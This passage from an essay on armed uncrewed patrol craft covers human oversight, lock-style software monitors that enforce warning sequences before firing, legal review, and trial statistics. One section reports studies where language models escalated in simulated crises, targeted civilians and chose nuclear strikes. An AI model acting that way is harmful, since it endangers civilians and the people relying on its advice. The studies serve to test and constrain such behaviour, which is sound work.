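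Too little work also causes trouble. Devitt (2023) notes in *Meaningful Human Command* that people lose concentration when a slow craft does nothing of interest for hours. Devitt's example of a remedy is the Australian Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that hands control to a remote operator when it needs human oversight. That helps, but an operator who takes over halfway through a chase needs a few seconds to learn what has already happened.

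Each extra approval uses some of the little time available. If a commander takes 20 seconds to answer a request for warning shots and another 20 to approve disabling fire, the full sequence against a 30-knot boat has to begin about 2,500 metres out instead of 1,900. The commander should start watching when the craft first orders the boat to stop, so that the request doesn't come as a surprise.

People also tend to accept a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) on students doing a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, those students missed it about 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed the same problems about 3% of the time. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students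 who had it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments they could see contradicted it. Students are not trained naval crews, but experiments with professional pilots found similar errors.

A computer's misidentification is harder to catch when the operator has little other information. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not see data from the wider air defence network. The person who approved the launch had almost no evidence except what came from the computer that had made the mistake.

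Simply distrusting the machine would be a mistake. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's system had recorded the airliner climbing, but men in the control room reported it descending, as an attacker might. They were under stress and were fighting small boats at the same time.

In both cases the person who decided needed the underlying facts more than a conclusion. The operator's screen should therefore show the boat's speed, course, distance and responses before any label such as "hostile", and the operator should record a judgment before seeing the software's. The commander should then ask what the operator can see, because people tend to say yes when asked "do you agree?" A supervisor can also count how often operators reject the software's suggestions, since a count of zero means either that the software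 is extremely good or that nobody is checking it.

### When the link drops

None of these people can decide anything if the craft loses contact, which will happen fairly often even without an enemy. If a link fails once an hour on average, for a minute at a time, an outage will interrupt about one in 20 full warning sequences. The link may also fail in only one direction, so that the operator can still fire but sees a frozen picture. The gun should therefore lock whenever the picture is more than a second or two old.

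Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended either to end the engagement or to get further instructions. It counts degraded communications as a kind of failure but has no separate rule for a lost link. A craft that has lost contact can't get instructions, so it has to end the engagement. The rules still need to cover what it does next.

| Response | Advantage | Main risk |
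|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Keeps the craft between the boat and the tankers | Someone may seize or ram it |
| Withdraw | Saves the craft | Anyone with a jammer can clear the area, and any hot pursuit ends |
| Continue under earlier authorisation | The sequence finishes on time | The craft may fire at a crew that has just begun to obey |
| Self-defence by software | May stop a real attack when nobody can answer | The craft may kill people it has misjudged |

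Devitt makes the best case for continuing under earlier authorisation. People think poorly under time pressure, so Devitt proposes that commanders watch a machine in simulations, decide beforehand what it may do, and record this in an "advance control directive". The directive is modelled on the document in which patients set out what treatment they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. It would make clear who was responsible, and commanders could write it with lawyers present.

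The medical comparison fails because a patient decides about risks to his own body, whereas a commander would be deciding about risks to strangers in a boat that nobody has yet seen. A doctor can also confirm that a patient is unconscious, but software can't reliably confirm that a crew has understood an order and refused it. Advance authority is therefore suitable for calls, sirens, lights and steering, but not for warning shots or disabling fire, because the facts that justified firing may change within seconds.

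Self-defence by software is the hardest to rule out. If the link fails while a boat full of explosives is 20 seconds from a tanker, the tanker's crew could die because the gun is locked. But under the invented figures used earlier for a shortened sequence, 44 innocent boats would ignore the warnings for every hostile one. Even at a port where one approaching boat in 100 was hostile, about four innocent boats would ignore them for every hostile one. A government that expected an attack to kill dozens of people might still accept that risk to innocent boats, and it could reduce the risk by closing the area and telling every local crew to stay out.

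That decision would depend on how likely an attack is, which a commander can judge from intelligence before the patrol but software cannot judge from a radar track. A navy facing such a threat could have a named commander authorise it for a few hours in one closed area. It would also need full senior review under Directive 3000.09, because the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels covers only weapons that an operator can supervise and stop. A coast guard on ordinary patrol should not have this option, except perhaps against an incoming missile, which has nobody aboard.

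On an ordinary patrol, the best response is to hold position with the gun locked. The craft should keep its siren and lights on, repeat the last approved order without threatening to fire, and warn the tankers and the nearest crewed vessel over a separate radio. If the suspect boat leaves, the craft can follow it at a distance, which may also keep a hot pursuit going. The craft should withdraw only if someone tries to board or ram it. If the suspect boat has already stopped, the craft should play a recorded message telling the boat's crew that an officer will contact them shortly and that the craft will not fire.

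When the link returns, the operator should look again, repeat the warning and ask for a new approval before taking any further step. The boat's crew may have changed course, called for help or misunderstood the silence.

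## Writing the sequence into software

People ashore decide whether to fire, but software on the craft can stop them from firing out of order. This only works if the drafter writes the warning sequence precisely enough for a computer to check it many times a second. Writing it this precisely also exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a prose rule.

### The sequence as a state machine

A state machine is a list of situations, called states, and the permitted moves between them. A patrol craft is always in exactly one of seven states: observe, hail, warn, non-lethal means, warning shots, disabling fire or stand down. If the list has no move from hail to disabling fire, the craft can't make that move, no matter who orders it.

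Every move to a stronger step requires that the boat has shown no sign of compliance since the last step, that somebody has recorded the legal basis, and that any human authorisation the new step needs is still valid. The table lists the additional conditions for each move, with waits based on the invented time budget used earlier.

| Move | Minimum wait | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Observe to hail | None | The radar track is steady |
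| Hail to warn | 10 seconds after the order to stop ends | No reply on any channel |
| Warn to non-lethal means | 10 seconds after the warning ends | The boat is at a safe distance for the device |
| Non-lethal means to warning shots | 10 seconds after the device stops, and 35 after the order to stop | The crew has had notice of the shots, and the water beyond the splash is clear |
| Warning shots to disabling fire | 25 seconds after the last shot | A final spoken warning ended at least 10 seconds ago, and a boarding team can reach the boat |
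| Any stronger step back to warn | None | Any sign of compliance; the gun locks and authorisations lapse |
| Any step to stand down | None | The boat stops or leaves, or anyone calls a halt |

The operator may skip non-lethal means after recording why none would work, and the commander may waive warning shots that would endanger other people. Except in self-defence, nobody may skip the order to stop or the final warning.

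"Any sign of compliance" needs a broad definition, such as a 10% drop in speed, a ten-degree turn away from the tankers, a radio reply or someone waving. The patrol will lose time if it mistakes a wave for surrender, but that is better than missing a real surrender, which may get someone killed. A smuggler could abuse this by slowing down briefly whenever the gun is about to fire. With the waits above, each feint would delay disabling fire by at least 75 seconds, in which a boat doing 20 knots covers about 770 metres. Some smugglers would escape this way, which a coast guard can accept provided it has a separate rule for boats that threaten lives.

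### The central rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) uses it to write out the collision regulations. Its operators refer to the future: G means "always", F means "at some future step" and U means "until". A monitor that has to allow or block a shot can check only the past, so the rule below uses O ("once"), the past-time version of F.

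G( fire → ( auth ∧ O{25–120}( shot ∧ O{35–600}( hail ) ) ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment of the patrol |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true as well |
| ∧ | And |
| O{25–120} | At least once, between 25 and 120 seconds earlier |
| O{35–600} | At least once, between 35 and 600 seconds earlier |
| fire | The gun is firing at this boat's engine |
| auth | A human authorisation for disabling fire against this boat is in force |
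| shot | The gun is firing a warning shot at this boat |
| hail | An order to this boat to stop has just ended |

The gun may fire at the engine only if there is a current authorisation, a warning shot came 25 to 120 seconds earlier, and an order to stop came 35 to 600 seconds before the warning shot. The lower limits give the crew time to obey, and the upper limits stop an operator from relying on a warning that the crew heard an hour ago.

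The direction of the implication matters most. The rule lists what must be true if the gun fires but never requires it to fire, so a craft that never fires satisfies the rule. Reversing the implication would repeat the *Dexter*'s mistake in code, because force would follow automatically once the list of warnings was complete.

The rule as written still permits a bad shot, because it doesn't mention compliance. The obvious repair is to add a second rule, that the boat has shown no sign of compliance since the latest warning shot. But suppose a boat slows after one warning shot and then speeds up again, and the operator fires another warning shot and, five seconds later, fires at the engine. The old warning shot satisfies the first rule and the new one satisfies the second, so the monitor allows a shot that gave the crew five seconds to react. The condition has to go inside the original rule:

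G( fire → ( auth ∧ ( ¬comply S{25–120} ( shot ∧ ( ¬comply S{35–600} hail ) ) ) ) )

"Comply" means the boat is showing a sign of compliance, ¬ means "not", and S means "since". "¬comply S{25–120} shot" is true if there was a warning shot 25 to 120 seconds ago and the boat has shown no sign of compliance since. The final spoken warning that *Saiga* requires fits between the warning shot and the disabling fire in the same way. If the commander has waived the warning shot, a recorded waiver replaces "shot".

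The monitor also needs a separate copy of the rule for every boat it tracks. Otherwise an order to one boat could unlock the gun against another.

### An encounter second by second

In this invented example, an unlit boat is doing 20 knots through a closed area in the territorial sea, 3,000 metres from the nearest tanker. The uncrewed craft keeps pace 150 metres to one side, and a cutter with a boarding team is ten minutes away.

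| Second | What happens | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator records the closure of the area as the legal basis and radios an order to stop | Allows the order |
| 15 | The order ends | Starts the 10-second wait |
| 25 | The boat holds its speed. The operator starts the siren and lights and gives notice of warning shots by loudspeaker | Allows the warning, which ends at 40 |
| 50 | The operator sounds the acoustic alarm for 10 seconds | Allows it at this distance |
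| 75 | The commander has approved warning shots, and the operator fires them ahead of the bow | Allows them, 60 seconds after the order |
| 80 | The operator warns that the next shots will hit the engine and tells the crew to move forward | Allows the warning, which ends at 90 |
| 102 | The commander approves disabling fire for 30 seconds | Records the approval |
| 104 | Radar shows the boat slowing to 17 knots | Records a sign of compliance |
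| 105 | The operator, who can't yet see the change on the video, pulls the trigger | Blocks the shot, cancels the approval and returns to warn |
| 108 | The operator tells the crew, "We see you slowing. Stop your engine." | Allows the message |
| 130 | The boat stops | Locks the gun and stands down |

At second 105, every other condition for disabling fire held. The commander had approved it three seconds earlier, the warning shot had come 30 seconds earlier, and the order to stop had ended a minute before the shot. Without "comply", the rule would have let the operator shoot at people who had begun to obey.

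The boat might only have slowed for a wave. The operator would then have had to start again with a new order. At 20 knots, the boat would still have been more than 1,100 metres from the tanker when disabling fire became possible again.

### How a loose self-defence rule cancels the others

An attack may leave no time for this sequence, so the monitor needs another way to unlock the gun:

G( fire → ( sequence ∨ defence ) )

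The symbol ∨ means "or", and "sequence" stands for everything to the right of the arrow in the previous rule. If "defence" is true, the monitor doesn't check the sequence, so a loose definition of "defence" would weaken the whole structure.

Suppose a drafter defines it as hostile intent, and then defines hostile intent as approaching the tankers at speed without answering the radio. In the encounter above, the boat meets that definition at second 25. The gun unlocks before the siren, the loudspeaker notice or any warning shot, even though the boat turns out to be obeying by second 104. In the invented figures used earlier, only about 0.2% of the boats that ignored the radio were hostile. The code would still contain every wait and every warning, which might reassure a reviewer, but none of them would keep the gun locked. The American definition has a similar weakness, since it extends to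 force that would impede a unit's mission.

A narrower branch could require all of the following:

- The operator, not the software, declares an attack on people and names who is in danger. A threat to the craft alone doesn't count.
- At its present speed and course, the boat could reach those people within 60 seconds.
- The operator has given a warning, or has declared that there is no time for one.
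- The declaration lapses after 10 seconds, or at once if the boat turns away.

At second 105 the boat was about three minutes from the tanker, so this branch would not have run. The 60 seconds is an invented figure, and a commander who expects explosive boats might choose a longer one. The distance test only stops someone from claiming an emergency when the boat is still far away. It can't show that a boat is attacking, because a fishing boat can also pass close to a tanker.

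Krasowski and Althoff's controller also has an emergency branch that overrides the ordinary rules, but theirs activates when a calculation of where the two vessels could go shows that a collision is close. Software can compute that from positions and speeds, but it can't compute intent in the same way, so a person has to make the declaration.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The idea of a separate program that can veto the use of a weapon goes back at least to *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009). Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, named the program after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that Arkin's governor is generally credited as the first working example of a machine that reasons explicitly about ethics.

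The governor sat between the software that proposed an attack and the controls that would carry it out. It allowed lethal force only if the attack broke no prohibition and at least one obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, required it. It then searched for the combination of weapon and release point that would do the least collateral damage. The laws of war were stored in long-term memory, which two people had to unlock before anyone could change them, and the rules of engagement for each mission were stored in short-term memory.

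Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft set to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, the aircraft found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a weapon release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

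These demonstrations showed that the logic worked when its inputs were correct. Arkin's team assumed that the aircraft could tell soldiers from civilians and report how certain it was. They also made up the weapon data and typed in the target's military value and a table of how much damage each value would justify. The governor calculated proportionality, but people had already made the difficult judgment when they filled in the table. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concluded that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response was proportionate.

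The design also fits a warning sequence imperfectly because its rules had no operator for "earlier". They described the present situation, such as a target being near a landmark, and the governor rebuilt its evidence each time the aircraft proposed an attack. A programmer could add a fact called "already warned", but would then need another program to determine when that fact was true. Temporal logic can work this out. A coast guard also has no use for the obligations, since nothing in *Saiga* requires a patrol to shoot.

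The independent researcher Musandu (2014) made the opposite objection, that a governor with a limited set of rules might block legitimate attacks. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had received little feedback and did not know whether the Pentagon would use his work.

### Monitors that can veto a learned controller

A learned controller is software that gets its behaviour from training instead of written instructions. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and receives a score. Engineers can't tell what such a controller will do by reading its code, so one option is to put a small, checkable program between it and the machinery.

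Krasowski and Althoff did this for steering. At each step their system worked out which manoeuvres complied with the collision regulations and let the controller choose only among those. In simulations using handmade situations and recorded traffic, the controller always obeyed the rules and never collided. Trained controllers without this check, including one whose training took the rules into account, often broke the rules and collided. The system guarantees compliance only when there is one other vessel, on the open sea, and its position and speed are measured without error. With three or more vessels the regulations can conflict, because a ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another.

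A gun is easier for the monitor to supervise than a rudder in one respect. The monitor can simply block a shot, because not firing is nearly always safe, but if it blocks a turn it also has to supply another manoeuvre, because the craft still needs a course.

Real sensors make errors, which Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) address in *Staying on Spec*. Their monitor predicts the range of positions and speeds that the other vessel could plausibly reach, and calculates the best and worst case for each rule. They tested it in simulation and on model vessels, one and 2.6 metres long, in artificial waves, and report that it detected risk better than existing measures. A gun monitor could work the same way. If radar put the slowing boat's speed between 16 and 19 knots, and the threshold for compliance was 18 knots, the monitor should block the shot because the boat might be complying.

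Such checks have to be fast. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that adapts and re-verifies a ship's controller when conditions go beyond those it was designed for. In a preliminary trial on a simplified traffic problem, this took seconds. The firing rule is much simpler to check because the monitor only compares a few recorded times.

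Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have created rules with the same structure. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's whole history and can therefore permit an action only if a required safeguard came first. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a monitor called Agent-C achieved 100% conformance with such rules across several benchmarks. The paper also found that language models could translate policies from ordinary language into formal rules.

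That last ability would save a drafter time, but the translation could be wrong. If a model wrote "warning or shot" where the policy had "warning and shot", the resulting monitor would follow its rule perfectly and still let the gun fire without a warning. A lawyer and an engineer should therefore work through example encounters together before approving the translation.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

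*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents the most ambitious recent design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would put legal orders into a form that a machine can check. A military would enter each autonomous system in a registry, link it to a responsible legal person, and attach its rules of engagement, the commander's intent and its mission plan. Each paragraph in these documents that could be expressed as a rule would have a machine-readable clause beside the ordinary text.

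A component called the legal interlock would check each proposed action against those clauses before the system acts. It could allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a control system that has information the interlock lacks. On a patrol craft, it might allow a repeated hail, escalate a request for warning shots to the commander, and deny disabling fire once the approval had expired.

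Three of its features would suit such a craft. A learned component could make the interlock stricter, for example by requiring another approval, but could never turn a denial into permission. The plan could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer for a chosen class of attack. If the craft lost its link, clauses stored in its hardware would continue to apply, and its authority would expire at limits set before launch.

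AULA is still a proposal. Its worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, not an armed vessel. Blycha and colleagues have yet to publish a formal specification or an account of how an attacker might defeat the system. They say simulations are under way but give no results. They cite tests in which a similar layer of fixed rules improved language models' answers to questions about government policy, but the researchers who ran the larger test advised against using such a layer in systems that act with much autonomy. Blycha and colleagues leave distinction (telling military targets from civilians) and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

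### Language models checked against written rules

A language model can read rules of engagement in their original wording, which seems to remove the need for formulas. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues tested this in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (April 2026), using a simulated military checkpoint with drones and ground robots. They wrote 30 rules. One sets the order for responding to an unknown vehicle: reconnoitre, identify, warn, and escalate only if the threat is confirmed. Another forbids violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and a third limits the system to defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous.

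For each command, the system picked the three rules whose wording best matched the command and gave them to a language model, which wrote a plan. The same model then received different instructions and judged whether the plan complied. The researchers gave four small models the same ten commands, including one to send everything to the east gate, which would have broken a rule against leaving any gate uncovered.

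Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten commands and took 4.17 seconds on average. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on 80% according to the judge and 70% under a stricter reading of the rules. Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command that involved an unknown vehicle, several events at once or a conflict with policy.

Ten commands are too few to justify trusting the best-scoring model with a weapon. A model that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. None of the ten was an order to use force. Because the planner and the judge were the same model, they may misread a rule in the same way. Neither would receive a prohibition that wasn't among the three selected rules. The models were small so that they could run on a computer in the field. Larger ones would probably do better, but using them wouldn't prevent the wrong rules from being selected.

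This system gives the order of steps to the model as a written instruction, which the model might not follow, whereas a state machine would prevent the craft from taking the steps out of order. A language model would be more useful on a patrol craft for translating a crew's radio reply or pointing out a rule the operator has overlooked, while the fixed monitor still controls the gun.

### What the monitor cannot know

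All these guarantees concern what the monitor has recorded, which may differ from what happened on the other boat. "Hail" becomes true when the loudspeaker finishes, even if engine noise drowned it out. "Comply" stays false if the crew responds in a way that nobody thought to list. A monitor set to detect a ten-degree turn would have missed the two-degree one that the British couple made for the Russian frigate. If two boats cross and the radar confuses them, the monitor may record one as having received the other's warnings.

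*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that somebody or something has to classify the situation before Arkin's governor can apply any coded rule, and that this is very hard even for people when fighters wear no uniforms. A small boat at night presents the same difficulty.

This gives weight to the objection that rules of engagement are too vague to code. The US standing rules, for example, leave commanders to judge whether intent is hostile. Arkin was more optimistic in an interview with Robohub, saying that simple logic was enough because the material was "so explicit in many cases". Both views can be right, because a single rule usually has both explicit and vague parts.

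| Words in the rule | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "After a warning" | Which warning the craft gave, from how far away and how long ago | Whether the crew could have understood it |
| "If the boat ignores it" | Speed, course and replies since then | Whether the crew is refusing |
| "Hostile intent" | How soon the boat could reach people | Whether it is attacking them |
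| "Last resort" | Which steps came first, and who waived any | Whether something milder would still work |
| "Proportionate" | Whether the commander has recorded an answer | Whether stopping the boat is worth the risk to those aboard |

The objection is a good reason not to build software that decides when to fire, but it is a weak argument against a lock, which needs only the middle column. The people who already had to interpret the vague words still do so, and the monitor checks that they have done it recently and for the right boat.

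Someone still has to choose the numbers in the middle column, and the right ones differ between a busy fishing harbour and a port under threat. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes a precedent in the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of automated behaviour, which the captain can then activate. A coast guard could set its waits and thresholds for each patrol in the same way. Feldman and colleagues also warn that designers can't foresee every context, so the software could still block a justified shot, as Musandu worries, though for a coast guard that is usually a better mistake than allowing an unjustified one.

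Coding only part of a rule also creates a new danger, because an operator who sees every software check turn green may take that as advice to shoot. The screen should therefore display "warnings complete", never "cleared to fire", and show the questions in the right-hand column until the commander has answered them.

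## Testing the system and accounting for force afterwards

A monitor blocks only the shots that its rules forbid, and the people who wrote the rules may have missed something. Other people therefore have to test the whole craft together with its operators before the first patrol. If the craft later fires at a boat, the service has to rescue anyone in the water and be able to prove what happened.

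### Legal review before the first patrol

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law "in some or all circumstances" (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*). Most states have joined the protocol, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) applies the article to weapons that use AI. The duty starts when a state studies or develops a weapon, so it applies in peacetime too. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal review. The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* notes that some other states outside the treaty have adopted review procedures.

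Article 36 may cover only warfare, which would exempt a coast guard craft used for policing. The coast guard should still carry out the same review, using the *Saiga* standard and human rights law, so that no armed craft goes to sea before a lawyer has examined it.

The reviewer should concentrate on the warning sequence, because that is the new method. The machine gun needs little attention, since navies have used similar ones for decades. The reviewer should establish whether the gun can fire at a boat that has begun to obey, whether an operator can declare an emergency when only the craft is in danger, and what the craft does with an unexpired approval if the link fails. Because Article 36 covers "some or all circumstances", the reviewer should also list the waters and conditions in which the craft may operate, since a craft that is lawful in a closed naval port may be unlawful off a fishing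 harbour.

A state also has to review a weapon again after modifying it, which is awkward for software that changes every few weeks. GCSP's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also change constantly, for guidance on when a learning system needs a new review. A patrol craft should be reviewed again after any update that affects when the gun unlocks, who approves a step, what counts as compliance or how the screen describes a boat. Software that keeps learning at sea would change without an update, and Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly can't be tested adequately. The developer should therefore stop the learning before the review begins.

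Reviewers have little official guidance on any of this. The Red Cross's main guide, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), is 20 years old, though *Keeping up with conflict* in The Strategist reported that an update was on the way.

### A test plan

The trials below use real boats and an unloaded gun that records where it would have fired. The operators should not know which trial they are in. The numbers are proposals.

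| Trial | What the testers do | What the craft and its operators must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Silent fishing boat | A boat with nets on deck and its radio off crosses the closed area on a steady course that misses the tankers | Try other channels, the siren and lights; nobody treats silence as an attack or asks to fire |
| Late compliance | The crew throttles back two seconds after the commander approves disabling fire | Lock the gun within three seconds of a 10% drop in speed, cancel the approval and return to warnings |
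| False distress call | A crew that has ignored the order sends a mayday and keeps heading for the tankers | Lock the gun, pass the call to the rescue authorities and treat it as real; the operator can still declare an attack on people if the evidence supports it |
| Spoofed position | Testers feed the satellite receiver a false signal that moves the craft three nautical miles towards the coast | Notice that radar and chart disagree with the receiver, and block any order that depends on the zone until the operator has confirmed the position |
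| Dropped link | Testers cut the link just after an approval, first in both directions and then in one | Lock the gun within two seconds, hold position and warn the tankers; ask for a new approval when the link returns |
| Swarm | Ten fishing boats and two attackers approach together | Track and warn each boat separately, call in more operators, and never let an order to one boat unlock the gun against another |

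The spoofing trial matters because a three-mile error would make a boat 13 miles out appear inside the territorial sea, where the coast guard could order it to stop for entering a closed area.

A craft with a broken gun would never fire wrongly in these trials, so the testers also need trials in which a boat does attack, to see whether the operator can respond in time. If the operators succeed in 59 out of 59 such trials, the testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 95%. A coast guard rarely meets attackers, so it might accept a lower rate than a navy would.

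### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the testers run 300 independent trials and see no wrongful escalation, meaning no step that the rules forbade on the facts available to the operator. If the true rate of wrongful escalation is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the trials leave plausible:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, or *p* ≈ 0.0099

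After 300 trials without a wrongful escalation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same limit. If a craft challenges two boats an hour, a 1% rate means an average of one wrongful escalation every 50 hours. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials, and even that rate would mean about one wrongful escalation every three weeks of continuous operation.

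The 1% figure is also an average over all the trials. If the testers divide 300 trials equally among the six situations in the table, each gets 50, and the true rate in any one of them could be nearly 6%. To show 1% for each situation, they would need 300 trials of each, or 1,800 in all.

Replaying the same recording 300 times through the same software adds almost nothing after the first run, so the testers have to vary the boats, weather, light and operators. Operators are the hardest to vary because each one takes part in many trials. If ten operators run 30 trials each and the mistakes come mainly from a few careless people, the testers have a sample of ten, not 300. Even if all ten perform perfectly, as many as a quarter of the service's operators could be prone to those mistakes.

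One wrongful escalation should fail that version of the software, and the trial count should restart from zero after the repair. The service should also limit the number of attempts. A craft that wrongly escalates in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test by luck, but if the developer can submit it ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 40%.

### What simulation cannot show

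Thousands of sea trials would be slow and expensive, so most testing will take place in simulation. A simulator can run the monitor through millions of combinations of speeds, delays and approvals, and it is the best way to find a missing condition like the one whose absence let a gunner fire five seconds after a warning shot.

In a simulation, however, the programmer decides whether a crew hears a warning. The earlier calculations assumed that 10% of innocent boats would ignore a loudspeaker and lights, and a simulator given that figure will only reproduce it. Measuring the true rate requires trials with people in real boats. A service could ask local fishermen to agree in advance to hear warnings at some point during a month's fishing, then record how many noticed them and what they thought the warnings meant. These volunteers will still be more alert than a crew that expects no warning.

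Operators in a simulator also know that nobody will die. For a more realistic test, an uncrewed craft could accompany a crewed cutter on ordinary patrols with its gun removed. Its operator would record each decision before hearing the cutter captain's, and reviewers could compare the two, although few of these patrols would involve dangerous encounters.

### Language models in simulated crises

A service that lets a language model advise its operators also needs to test whether the model tends to escalate. Researchers have found since 2024 that these models often escalate in simulated crises, although those simulations involved governments rather than patrol boats.

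In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated to some extent, often suddenly, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The researchers cautioned that their prompts had probably influenced the results.

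Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of that experiment with one small model. Telling the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. That conclusion is broad for ten runs per setting of one model, especially as some escalation remained in every version. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the de-escalation prompt may have had drawbacks that the score doesn't capture.

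*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined what three models chose to attack in 90 simulated conflicts. All three targeted civilian objects, but Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 2.5 only 0.90 times. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on. The average civilian casualty score of their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

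In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play rival leaders in a tournament of 21 nuclear crises. Eight of the roughly 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios.

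The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of those answers were threats. When the researchers asked the same question five times with the options shuffled, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. They used the more random setting that Elbaum and Panter had started with, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

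The language of a prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only that language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

These percentages can't predict how often a patrol craft would escalate wrongly, because the models played governments in contests they could lose and chose from menus the researchers had written. If a fixed monitor controls the gun, the main risk is that an operator accepts bad advice from the model.

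The experiments are more useful as a guide to what a service should test. A boat heading for a tanker creates a deadline, so testers should check whether the model's advice becomes harsher as time runs out, even when the evidence of an attack has not changed. Letting the boat go should always be an option, and a model that never recommends it is unsuitable for police work. Testers should run each encounter many times and in every language the craft uses. They also need to test the exact model that will go to sea, since none of these studies used the newest models of late 2026.

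### Rescuing people without a crew

Disabling fire may leave people in the water, and the patrol must then help them, whatever they did. Article 98 of UNCLOS requires states to make their ships' masters assist anyone in danger of being lost at sea, as far as they can without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. In armed conflict, the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to take all possible measures after an engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked. An uncrewed craft has no crew or passengers to endanger, so its operator has fewer grounds for staying away than the master of a crewed ship.

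In June 2026 a US Navy Corsair, an uncrewed boat, did part of this work. A US Army Apache helicopter had crashed off Oman with two people aboard. President Trump said Iran had shot it down. The Corsair found the two in the water, they climbed aboard, and it carried them to where a helicopter could hoist them up. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members* (2026) reported that the rescue took about two hours and that US officials called it the first of its kind.

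A second rescue followed on 4 December, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Global Times' *US F-16 crashes near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a Corsair took part in the rescue. Central Command confirmed that the pilot was safe. The public accounts give few details of what the boat did, so the June case is better evidence.

The two soldiers rescued in June were able to climb aboard the Corsair, which an injured or unconscious person could not do. The Corsair is 24 feet long and carries 1,000 pounds, according to The Maritime Executive's *USV Rescues Two U.S. Army Helicopter Pilots*. That is about five adults with no other cargo, while the boat that the US Coast Guard stopped off Point Loma in 2025 had eight people in it.

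A patrol craft that may fire at boats should therefore carry a ladder that reaches below the waterline, a life raft it can release, a thermal camera and a way to stop its propeller when swimmers are close. It also needs help from a crewed boat or aircraft. People may survive two hours in the water in the Gulf of Oman in June, but in very cold water they can lose the use of their hands in about ten minutes. Before approving disabling fire, the commander should know how many people are in the boat and how soon a rescue boat or helicopter could reach them. The operator should also tell survivors that the gun is locked, since they may be afraid to climb onto the craft that has just shot at them.

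### Reports, investigations and compensation

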